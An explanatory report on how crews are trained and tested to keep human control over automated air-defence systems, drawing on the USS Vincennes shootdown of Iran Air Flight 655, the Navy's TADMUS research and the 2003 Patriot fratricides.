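# Training and Testing Crews to Keep Human Control of Automated Air-Defence Systems

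## What an air-defence crew supervises and what training is meant to secure

Air-defence systems protect troops, cities and ships against aircraft and missiles. A modern system links a radar, computers and missile launchers, and its software can handle an engagement from first radar contact to interception with hardly any human help. Armed forces still put people at the consoles, largely because the software sometimes mistakes a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat. They rely on training to make crews good at catching these mistakes.

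Much of what the public knows about this work concerns Patriot, a truck-mounted system that the U.S. Army fielded in 1984 against aircraft and upgraded from 1988 to intercept ballistic missiles too. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the inquiries that followed made details of the crews' work public. The record is mostly American. Other countries also use Patriot, but their forces select, train and rotate crews in their own ways, so findings about the machine probably apply to them better than findings about the training.

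Much of the record also comes from one person, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recounts that he urged caution about the system's automation in 1992, but the Army ignored him. Few people know the subject better, though he is also defending his own warning.

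An engagement is the decision and action of firing on a target, from assigning a weapon to impact or abort. Fratricide is an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. A crew that shoots down a civil airliner has made a mistaken engagement but has not committed fratricide. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, listed three fratricides involving Patriot in 2003, because it included an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery. Hawley counts the two in which Patriot fired, and only those bear on how air-defence crews perform. The opposite error is to hold fire against a real missile. A fair test of training has to measure both errors, because a crew that never fired would never commit fratricide.

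### The crew and the post above it

Patriot's basic unit is the battery. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the only part of a battery with people in it during an air battle is the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. From there the crew runs the radar and up to eight launchers by remote control. The manual predates Patriot's anti-missile role, and the equipment has changed since, but *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), an Army-sponsored interview study, describes much the same crew. The tactical control officer sits at one console, an enlisted tactical control assistant sits at the other, and a third soldier handles communications. One console operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft.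 Drzymala and colleagues describe this "friendly protect" duty as the officer's main job.

The batteries come under a battalion post, the information and coordination central, where a tactical director and an assistant work at similar screens. In the 1987 layout, the post controlled up to six batteries. It has no radar of its own. Its computers merge data from the batteries' radars, and its crew settles disagreements when two units give the same aircraft different identities. The post answers to an Army brigade and to Air Force controllers. A battery's crew therefore gets much of its information about friendly flights over data links and by voice.

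### One engagement, step by step

In the first stage, detection, Patriot's radar steers its beam electronically across an assigned sector rather than rotating. When it finds something, the software opens a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and assigned type. The battalion's computers compare the new track with those from other batteries and merge the ones that seem to belong to a single object. People do little at this stage, but beforehand they map the terrain and set the lowest angle at which the radar will search.

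The software then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The crew can compare the track's speed, height and heading with what they know from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft are due to fly.

Identification, which means deciding whose object it is, uses a points system. The U.S. Army manual of 1987 describes software that rescores each track every few seconds. A track gains points for friendly behaviour, such as flying in an agreed safe-passage corridor, and can lose points for jamming the radar or appearing suddenly. The total places the track somewhere between friend and hostile. Commanders choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension and war. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded radio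 query and reads the aircraft's reply. A valid reply in the military's Mode 4 code makes the track a "true friend" at once, whatever its score.

An operator can overrule most of these labels with a switch, but the Army preferred automatic identification because it judged the software faster and more consistent than people. This setting is separate from the choice of how to fire, so a crew that approves every shot by hand will usually be approving shots at targets the software has already labelled hostile.

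The next step is the decision to fire. The software ranks eligible targets by threat in a queue shown on both consoles. Everything up to this point can run identically in semi-automatic and automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire unless a person authorises the engagement. The operator selects a track and presses the engage switch, once for each target. In automatic mode the system works through the queue itself and fires unless a person stops it. The crew watches and can still step in or engage a target by hand.

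Firing is automatic either way. The control station sends guidance data to a launcher, the launcher runs its countdown, and the radar picks up the missile and steers it towards the target. The operator can still abort by destroying the missile in flight. In the 1987 system, one way to do this was to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroyed any missile in the air but also dropped every track the battery held.

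Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, allowed about 20 seconds for detecting a launch, 10 to 60 for the crew's checks, and another 20 for choosing a launcher and loading its data. These estimates come from student slides for a course at MIT and are good to an order of magnitude at best. By comparison, one of Iraq's short-range missiles had a flight time of three to four minutes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the crew in one of the 2003 shootdowns had less than ten seconds to decide. Part of the difference probably comes from when each count starts. Bertuccelli's sequence begins with a launch that distant sensors help to report, while a crew that suddenly sees an apparent missile heading for its own radar has no such early warning.

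### Ballistic missiles and the pull towards automatic mode

A tactical ballistic missile burns its rocket motor only at the start of its flight and then follows a ballistic arc, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997). Only a computer can calculate this arc quickly, and Hawley considers the details of a missile engagement too complex and too fast for anyone to work through by hand. If many missiles arrive together, a crew that approves shots one at a time may still be dealing with the first few when the rest come down. There is therefore a real case for automatic mode, which Hawley accepts. He warns against crews trusting the system too little as well as too much.

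When Patriot entered service, the Army advised crews to stay out of automatic mode because the targets were aircraft. Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when they faced Iraq's Scud missiles. The Army judged the results a triumph, though outside scientists such as Theodore Postol of MIT disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. Reliance on automatic mode grew after the war.

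Hawley traces the trouble to the origin of Patriot's automatic logic. An engineer at the system's main contractor once told him that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic-missile system, deployed briefly in the 1970s. The evidence for this lineage is thin, since it comes from one remembered conversation, but the comparison is useful even if the lineage is wrong. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission, the computer would run the battle. There was little at that altitude to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war the people in charge would have accepted almost any risk of a mistaken shot.

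Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly jets, airliners and helicopters may share with the enemy. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" there, meaning it handles clear cases well and ambiguous ones unreliably. He also complains that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, because between switching it on and stopping a shot, the crew has few chances to influence how the software chooses targets.

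Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles, as batteries did in 2003, protects aircraft only while the software classifies them as aircraft. If it classifies a jet as a ballistic missile, the system can fire on the jet automatically.

The Defense Science Board reached much the same view as Hawley, but on different grounds. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, whereas crews in 2003 faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 allied flights.

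Aegis is the U.S. Navy's counterpart to Patriot. Cruisers and destroyers carry it, and its radar, computers and missiles do much the same work. Patriot has two people at screens in a truck, while an Aegis ship has a team in its combat information centre. Each member follows part of the picture and reports upwards, and the captain or an officer acting for the captain decides whether to fire. Hawley likened the larger command post that the Army tried out for Patriot after 2003 to this room. A bigger team has more chances both to spot a wrong identification and to pass one along.

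### What the work demands of people

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes to start, change or stop it, instead of doing each step by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while thinking about spacecraft so distant that commands from the ground arrive late. He drew up a ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies to air defence. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to these adjacent levels, which makes the switch between them look minor.

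The operator's job changes greatly between semi-automatic and automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the work resembles that on Hawk, the older missile system that Patriot followed. In automatic mode, the operator mostly watches, and must also remember which mode is on. An officer who believes the battery needs approval to fire, when it is set to fire by itself, may give an order that has a very different effect from the one intended.

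Vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for rare events over long periods and to notice them, is hard to sustain. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, according to Drzymala and colleagues.

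Part of the panic comes from having to rebuild situation awareness, which involves perceiving what is in the environment, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. An operator with good situation awareness sees a fast, descending track, recognises that it lies on the route home for a friendly squadron, and expects it to level off. Someone who has only watched the symbol move has just the first part. The skill fades without use. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers' skill in tracking everything else in the air had declined because twelve years of training had focused mainly on ballistic missiles.

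Automation bias is accepting what an automated system recommends without adequate checking. For example, a crew might accept the screen's label of a track as a missile without checking whether its speed and height fit. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight difficulties by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, and automation bias came second from last. Many of the soldiers said their training had repeatedly stressed the danger of blind trust. Yet the technical specialists among them, who knew the system best, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The groups were too small to settle anything, but the pattern fits the possibility that people need to understand the software fairly well before they can see how it might mislead them.

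Training should build adaptive expertise as well as routine expertise. Routine expertise is skill at carrying out known procedures quickly and correctly, such as setting up the radar or working through the switch actions for a launch. Adaptive expertise is skill at recognising and handling situations that no procedure or drill has covered. If a missile track appears on one battery's screen and no other radar can see it, an operator with only routine expertise carries out the missile drill, while one with adaptive expertise wonders why only one radar would see a real missile and asks the battalion.

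Hawley and colleagues give a reason why the second kind matters more as automation grows. They use the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between acts that people perform without thinking, acts that follow a stored rule, and problems for which no rule exists. Software takes over most of the first group and much of the second, which leaves the crew mainly with the third. A training programme made up of drills therefore gives people the most practice at the part of the job that the machine already does.

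### Why training should work, and what the argument assumes

The case for training as a safeguard is that the machine is rarely wrong, that a skilled person will notice when it is, and that there will be time to act. Each claim is plausible but rests on an assumption that can fail in a real engagement.

Calling a system "rarely wrong" assumes that its errors are rare in the conditions of the actual war, and rare compared with the number of real targets. A system can be right about almost every aircraft it sees and still be wrong about a large share of the objects it identifies as targets. Suppose software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 flights. Over 41,000 flights, that produces about two false missiles. If nine real ones arrive in the same period, nearly one in five of the "missiles" on the screen is a friendly aircraft, which is close to what happened in Iraq.

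Some research supports the claim that a skilled person will notice an error. Hawley and colleagues cite studies of expert performance in which highly skilled people kept their situation awareness with less effort than others and recovered it faster after an interruption. The studies come from work that resembles air defence, so they support the claim but do not prove it for Patriot. The claim also assumes that simulator practice carries over to faults nobody has simulated, since instructors cannot rehearse a failure they do not know about. The crew also needs some evidence that does not come from the software that made the error. If the radar misreads an aircraft and the links to other units are poor, even an excellent operator may have nothing to check the label against.

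A crew has time to act only if enough seconds remain after someone notices a problem and the console offers a way to use them. As a rough calculation, suppose the software has wrongly marked a friendly aircraft as a target. Let *n* be the probability that the crew notices the error, and *t* the probability that, having noticed, they stop the shot in time. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, so the probability that the shot goes ahead is 1 − *nt*. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the crew approves, so the probability is about 1 − *n*, because the shot is not fired if the crew has doubts and runs out of time.

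With *n* and *t* both at 0.9, the mistaken shot goes ahead 19% of the time in automatic mode and 10% in semi-automatic. If *t* falls to 0.3, as it might when the crew has only a few seconds to decide, the automatic figure rises to 73%, and even a crew that always noticed the mistake would lower it only to 70%. These numbers are invented, and in practice a skilled crew notices sooner and so has more time to act. Still, when decision time is very short, better training can remove only a small part of the risk. Semi-automatic mode would remove more of it, but it would also let through some real missiles because the crew was too slow to approve firing at them.

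The first two claims also work against each other. The less often the software fails, the less practice the crew gets at catching failures and the more reason it has to trust what the screen shows. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment on a simulated command task in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed. Hawley calls the result a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is not good enough to leave alone and people are poor at stepping in. He doubts whether anyone can say what "adequately trained" means for such a job, although American policy on autonomous weapons relies on trained operators.

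The Army could have tested the argument before 2003. Operational tests, which are trials with ordinary crews under realistic conditions, had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley reviewed two decades of assessments and test reports and found that the Army assumed operators would make up for the fault but never checked whether they could.

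## USS Vincennes, 1988, and the Navy's research on training teams under stress

Fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the U.S. Navy had to ask what errors a trained crew can catch. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The case is nearly the reverse of the Patriot problem, because the ship's computers held correct data on the airliner throughout, but the crew members reading that data came to believe something else.

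The main account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Fogarty could compare the crew's testimony with a second-by-second record because Vincennes had taped its radar measurements and the buttons most operators pressed, though not those pressed by the captain and the two officers closest to him. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, ran its own inquiry. Iran sued the United States and complained in its written pleading, *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), that ICAO took much of its account from the American report and could not check it. Iran was a party to the dispute, but its complaint is a fair reason to give less weight to agreement between the two inquiries.

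### Seven minutes

When the airliner took off, at 06:47 UTC, Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats, during which it entered Iran's territorial waters. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield. The crew had intelligence reports that Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved there and that an attack was possible over the 4 July weekend. Standing orders required ships to label every track coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner that label as it crossed the coast.

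About three minutes into the flight, the sailor supervising identification announced a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this. Rogers had told the task force commander that Vincennes would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He held off at 20 miles because the crew had detected no fighter radar. The aircraft kept approaching, and Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, 8 miles from the ship.

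Nobody on the airliner had answered the ship's warnings. According to UPI (1988), ICAO's experts counted seven challenges on a military distress frequency that the Airbus had no equipment to receive, and four on the civil distress frequency, which Iran Air told its crews to monitor. ICAO (1989) found the pilots properly qualified. Fogarty thought they were probably not listening to the distress frequency, since they were climbing out and talking to two control centres. It was also unclear from the warnings which aircraft the ship was addressing. The captain took the silence as a sign of hostile intent, although the briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency.

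### The recorded data and the crew's version

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, from take-off to impact | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Height at 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| Height at 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,000 to 8,000 feet (one operator), 10,000 feet and falling (another) |
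| Speed near launch | about 380 knots | 445 knots |

Military and civil aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The false Mode II reading probably came from the way the identification supervisor's IFF display worked. It showed replies from a patch of airspace that the operator had to position by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner just after take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the patch stayed over Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked on the airfield could have replied to the ship's query, and its code would have appeared while the airliner was selected. Fogarty could not identify the aircraft. The ship's central computer, which matches replies to tracks, never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

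The error about height is harder to explain. The large screens in the combat information centre could not show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who managed the tracks, feared that the gun battle was distracting the officers and called out updates whenever the voice circuit fell quiet. The heights that reached the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, after which the coordinator wrongly reported that it was descending.

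Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out the range, which was falling, or swapped the two numbers. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously misinterpret new data to fit that belief. They reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed, and nobody tested the idea on this crew, so their explanation is best treated as an informed guess.

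Memory may also account for part of the discrepancy. One air controller recalled a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Fogarty's list of the circuits on the ship's tape recorders does not include the internal one that carried the reports of a descent, so the evidence for those reports is testimony. Three other sailors backed the coordinator, though they may not have reached the same belief independently. ICAO agrees, in a statement of cause quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, that the crew reported a descent while the Airbus was climbing.

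The tapes also show that the system first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131 to match the number that the American frigate USS Sides was using. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes briefly called up 4474 during the last two minutes and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, very close to the wrong speed that colleagues remembered for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up caused by two aircraft sharing a number, because he found that no two had done so at the same time. Someone could still have read the old number's data by mistake, although nothing shows that these figures reached the captain.

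Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and had no Aegis system. Its captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of its crew took it for an Iranian airliner. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Vincennes, because the aircraft was crossing Sides's path rather than flying towards it, but it shows that people could read the available data correctly at the time.

### A human decision, made with poor procedures

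People made the decision to fire. The captain had to turn a key, and others had to authorise the missile launch step by step. One operator asked the system more than twenty times to assign a guidance radar, but each request failed because the officer coordinating air defence had not finished the authorisation sequence and kept pressing the wrong buttons. The ship's one working close-in gun was in automatic mode, but with a hold-fire setting on. The crew trusted what they heard from one another over the numbers on their own consoles, so this was not automation bias in the ordinary sense. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the computer's data alone, Vincennes might not have fired.

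It is less clear whether a correct altitude reading would have saved the airliner, and the senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and an unidentified aircraft approaching in silence from a military airfield would have looked dangerous anyway. If Crist was right, a crew trained to check its readings could have prevented the shootdown. If Crowe was right, most of the danger came from the "assumed enemy" label and the rules for what counted as evidence against it, which console practice would not change.

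Iran rejects the description of the event as an accident. Citing ICAO, it points out that the flight was well inside its twenty-mile-wide airway, that airliners used the route about twice a day, and that the ship had the flight schedule on board. Fogarty's findings support much of this. The identification supervisor looked at the schedule when the track appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The officers also found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the middle of the airway, because the airliners they had seen before kept to the centre line.

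The crew's mistaken account then went up the chain of command. The task force commander approved the engagement without a live data link to check what Vincennes reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first told the public the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its normal corridor.

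Vincennes held the highest ratings for training and readiness when it left for the Gulf. Its crew had practised against small boats, missiles and simulated suicide aircraft, fired two missiles successfully, and completed three exercises on the rules for opening fire. In one exercise they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic near an air base in the Philippines. They relied mainly on Mode 4 IFF, which cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy aircraft. Because the ship left early, it also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf.

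Captain Rogers had also rearranged the team. He moved the most experienced air-defence officer to a seat beside his own, with the extra job of reporting to headquarters by radio, and left a less experienced officer as the ship's air-defence coordinator. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on what the operators were reporting. The experienced officer could have glanced at the display directly in front of the seat and seen that the aircraft was climbing, but passed on the reports of a descent as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted an officer for not verifying such information, and that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew.

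Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects crews of ships like Vincennes and train those crews amid real or simulated civilian air traffic. Crist added that battle simulations should measure how well people perform under peak load.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The Navy responded to the call for research with a programme named Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for about nine years from 1990. Laboratories in Orlando worked on training and others in San Diego on displays. Joan Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists in Orlando, edited the book that sums up most of the programme's results.

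Coordination training was based on the observation that good teams communicate differently when they get busy. In quiet periods, members ask each other for information. Under load, members of the better teams send information a colleague will need before the colleague asks, which the researchers call implicit coordination. This requires a shared understanding of who needs what. Trainers taught teams to recognise the signs of overload and switch to implicit coordination deliberately. They also had leaders give short summaries of the situation as they saw it.

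Stress exposure training is designed for individuals. Trainees first learn how stress affects attention and judgement, then practise ways of coping with it, and finally do their normal task while instructors add increasing amounts of noise, time pressure and extra work. The method is based on the assumption that a person who has learned to cope with one kind of pressure will cope with another.

The third method, guided team self-correction, changed the debrief. After a naval exercise, an instructor would typically go through events in order and tell the team what it did wrong. In guided team self-correction, the instructor sets the topics and the team mostly diagnoses its own performance. The topics come from a model of teamwork with four parts: exchanging information, communicating clearly, backing each other up, and showing initiative and leadership. Backing each other up includes noticing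 and correcting a colleague's error, which nobody did for the information coordinator on Vincennes.

The designers in San Diego developed an experimental console display that gathered the evidence about a selected track in one place and arranged it for and against competing explanations, such as "fighter" and "airliner". A commander inclined to identify the track as an F-14 would also see the evidence against it, such as the climbing flight path and the lack of fighter radar emissions. Crowe had asked for a simpler change after visiting a mock-up of the Aegis command centre. He wanted the main screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

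### What the experiments measured

Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers, Tannenbaum and Salas tested the new debrief on Navy command-and-control teams in *Guided team self-correction* (2008). They compared teams that used guided self-correction with teams that had the usual chronological debrief. In the first study, with 25 teams, the guided teams developed a more accurate understanding of teamwork, judged against the experts' model. In the second, with 13 teams, the guided teams showed better teamwork and had better outcomes in the exercises.

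These results come from real Navy teams, and the comparison is realistic because it was with the Navy's normal practice rather than no training. However, there were few teams. If the researchers divided the 13 teams as evenly as possible and used a standard statistical test, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations to count as significant. For 25 teams, the threshold is about 0.8. Both are large effects by the usual conventions in psychology. An experiment that can detect only large effects tends to exaggerate the ones it finds, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than any estimate of their size.

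Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty led the main experiment on coordination training. Sixty officers in five-person command teams worked through lower- and higher-stress scenarios in a simulated combat information centre. Observers rated the teams, and the researchers analysed who told what to whom. The trained teams improved and did better than a control group. There were only about a dozen teams, so the same caution about sample size applies.

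It is uncertain how stressful the scenarios were. Sperry, in *Distinguishing the Communication and Coordination Differences Between Superior and Good Teams*, found that high stress made teams less oriented towards teamwork and worsened their communication and coordination. Another analysis from the same research found no conclusive effect of stress level on performance. If the "high stress" scenarios only sometimes made teams worse, the experiments provide little evidence of how well the training would work on a ship that is firing its guns and heeling over at 30 knots.

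Researchers evaluated two smaller tools with measures even further removed from performance in an engagement. In an experiment that York University summarises, Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (2001) gave trainees an hour of computer-based instruction in the experts' model of teamwork. Afterwards the trainees were more consistent in sorting cards to show how they thought teamwork fits together. Duncan describes the Team Model Trainer, a desktop program that played simulated team conversations alongside a scenario to teach sailors what their colleagues' jobs involved. Navy personnel who used it learned more about those jobs, and their teams performed better.

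A shared understanding of teamwork is useful, but it doesn't guarantee a correct picture of what is in the air. Most of the people dealing with Flight 655 shared the same wrong picture. The information coordinator volunteered updates before anyone asked, as implicit coordination encourages, and this would have scored highly on a measure that counted only how often people offered information. But nobody on the team compared the updates with a display. The TADMUS debrief covers this kind of check under "backing up", but a general teamwork score can rise even if a team gets no better at it.

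### From better scores to fewer mistaken engagements

The Navy turned some of this research into products, including a self-paced computer trainer intended for ships, and Navy instructors adopted the guided debrief under the name Team Dimensional Training. It is hard to establish how widely crews used this debrief. In 2008 Smith-Jentsch and colleagues still described the chronological, instructor-led debrief as more typical for the teams they studied. No public study seems to have followed trained and untrained crews to sea and compared how often they misidentified aircraft. The Army nevertheless drew on the Navy's conclusions when it tried to retrain Patriot crews after 2003.

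Such a study would be difficult because mistaken engagements are so rare. If a fleet had one every ten years on average, about 37% of decades would pass without any. If training halved the rate, about 61% would. A decade without a mistaken engagement would therefore be only weak evidence that the training had worked, and a single mistake, such as when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024, would not prove that the training had failed.

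The argument for this training therefore rests mostly on simulator results, and conditions in a simulator differ greatly from those at sea. A crew in a simulator knows that something is about to happen, and the instructor knows the true identity of every track and has usually chosen the ambiguities in advance. The Vincennes crew faced an IFF display set to receive signals from the wrong place, a late airliner and a jammed gun, a combination that no instructor had scripted. Trained teams also break up as sailors change posts, and may lose their skill at working together. The TADMUS experiments show at most that these methods improve how teams work in exercises. Such teams could plausibly also make fewer mistaken engagements, but the experiments did not test this.

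Aggregate scores can also hide the error that matters most, which is mistaking an airliner for a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. According to the task force's analysis, 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew that assumed every challenged aircraft from Iran was military would have been right nearly every time, and would score well in an exercise with the same mix of aircraft.

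Fogarty proposed a more direct test in 1988. In live missile exercises, some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners and transmit airliners' codes, while others nearby would simulate attackers. Evaluators could then count how many "airliners" a crew shot at and how many attackers it let through.

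## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews entered the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 without having faced a test like the one Fogarty proposed, although Hawley mentions anecdotes of near misses in the 1991 war. Crews failed to catch one system error on 22 March and another on 2 April, and three airmen died.

The UK published a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first case, the loss of a British Tornado, and the summary discusses each contributory factor. Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, released only a short summary on the second case, the loss of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The reports of the U.S. Army's board of inquiry are classified, and outsiders know them mainly through phrases that Hawley quotes.

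### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down the aircraft. At 02:48 local time the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

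It is not quite certain whether the battery was in automatic mode. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says Patriot batteries were in that mode at the time, but according to the British summary, the crew had about a minute to decide and then launched the missile. The British version is more plausible, because batteries in 2003 restricted automatic fire to ballistic missiles and the software had labelled the Tornado as something else. A crew member probably accepted that label and approved the shot.

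A minute is a long time for a Patriot crew. Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds for one shootdown presumably doesn't refer to the Tornado. The British board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the software would have reclassified it. But waiting must have looked dangerous to the crew, who sat close to the radar that an anti-radiation missile would hit.

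### The F/A-18

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar seemed to be targeting the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and it had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile.

By then commanders had grown wary of automatic fire. Hawley recounts that after the Tornado's loss they had batteries put their launchers on standby, where they could not fire. The commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before a missile was launched. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the software kept classifying tracks and choosing targets. This improvised arrangement failed less than two weeks after it began.

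On the night of 2 April, two F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version of what followed. One battery told the battalion post that it had detected an Iraqi missile, and the post designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops around it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

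The tactical director at the battalion post then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account the director only wanted the battery prepared to fire. The effect of the order depended on a setting at the batteries:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

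In semi-automatic mode, a person would still have had to decide to fire after the launchers were brought to ready. In automatic mode, the software already had a target, so the system fired once the first launcher became available. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement also made the mode easy to forget, because both modes produced the same result while the launchers could not fire, and nothing at the batteries would have reminded the director which one was on.

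The Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that two missiles had launched and tried to evade them. His father, who got the details from Navy officials, said the missiles hit in less than ten seconds (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*).

Central Command's summary supports part of the mode-error account. According to the excerpts quoted by NBC News, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated in the process". This wording fits an order about the launchers' state better than it fits the Post's paraphrase, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to the same summary, the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire. If so, White would have had a few more seconds and a last check without the mode error, but the people making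 that check already believed the missile was real, and the director might well have ordered the shot anyway.

The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command's investigators concluded that the crews had mistaken White's jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007 and 2011. In the 2017 account, however, electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was no object. The interceptor flew towards this point, switched on its seeker to find a ballistic missile, and instead found the F/A-18, which was there by chance.

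Hawley does not explain the change. Analysts were still working on this shootdown nearly a year later, since the Defense Science Board was briefed on an "additional assessment" of it in March 2004. The board warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. The difference matters for training because the two errors call for different checks. A crew can query a misread jet by IFF, or notice that it is too slow for a missile. Those checks may not expose a false track, which has no transponder to answer and whose speed and height may match a missile's. The best check is whether another radar shows the same track, but on 2 April another radar apparently did.

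After this second shootdown the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each engagement, and Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be obtained. Patriot units fired no more missiles in the war, and by luck Iraq fired none that they needed to stop.

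### Failures of equipment, procedure and command

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, five of which concern Patriot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators instead attributed the misidentification to a failure of the British aircraft's IFF. The findings are compatible, because the Tornado would probably have survived if either its IFF transponder or Patriot's classification had worked.

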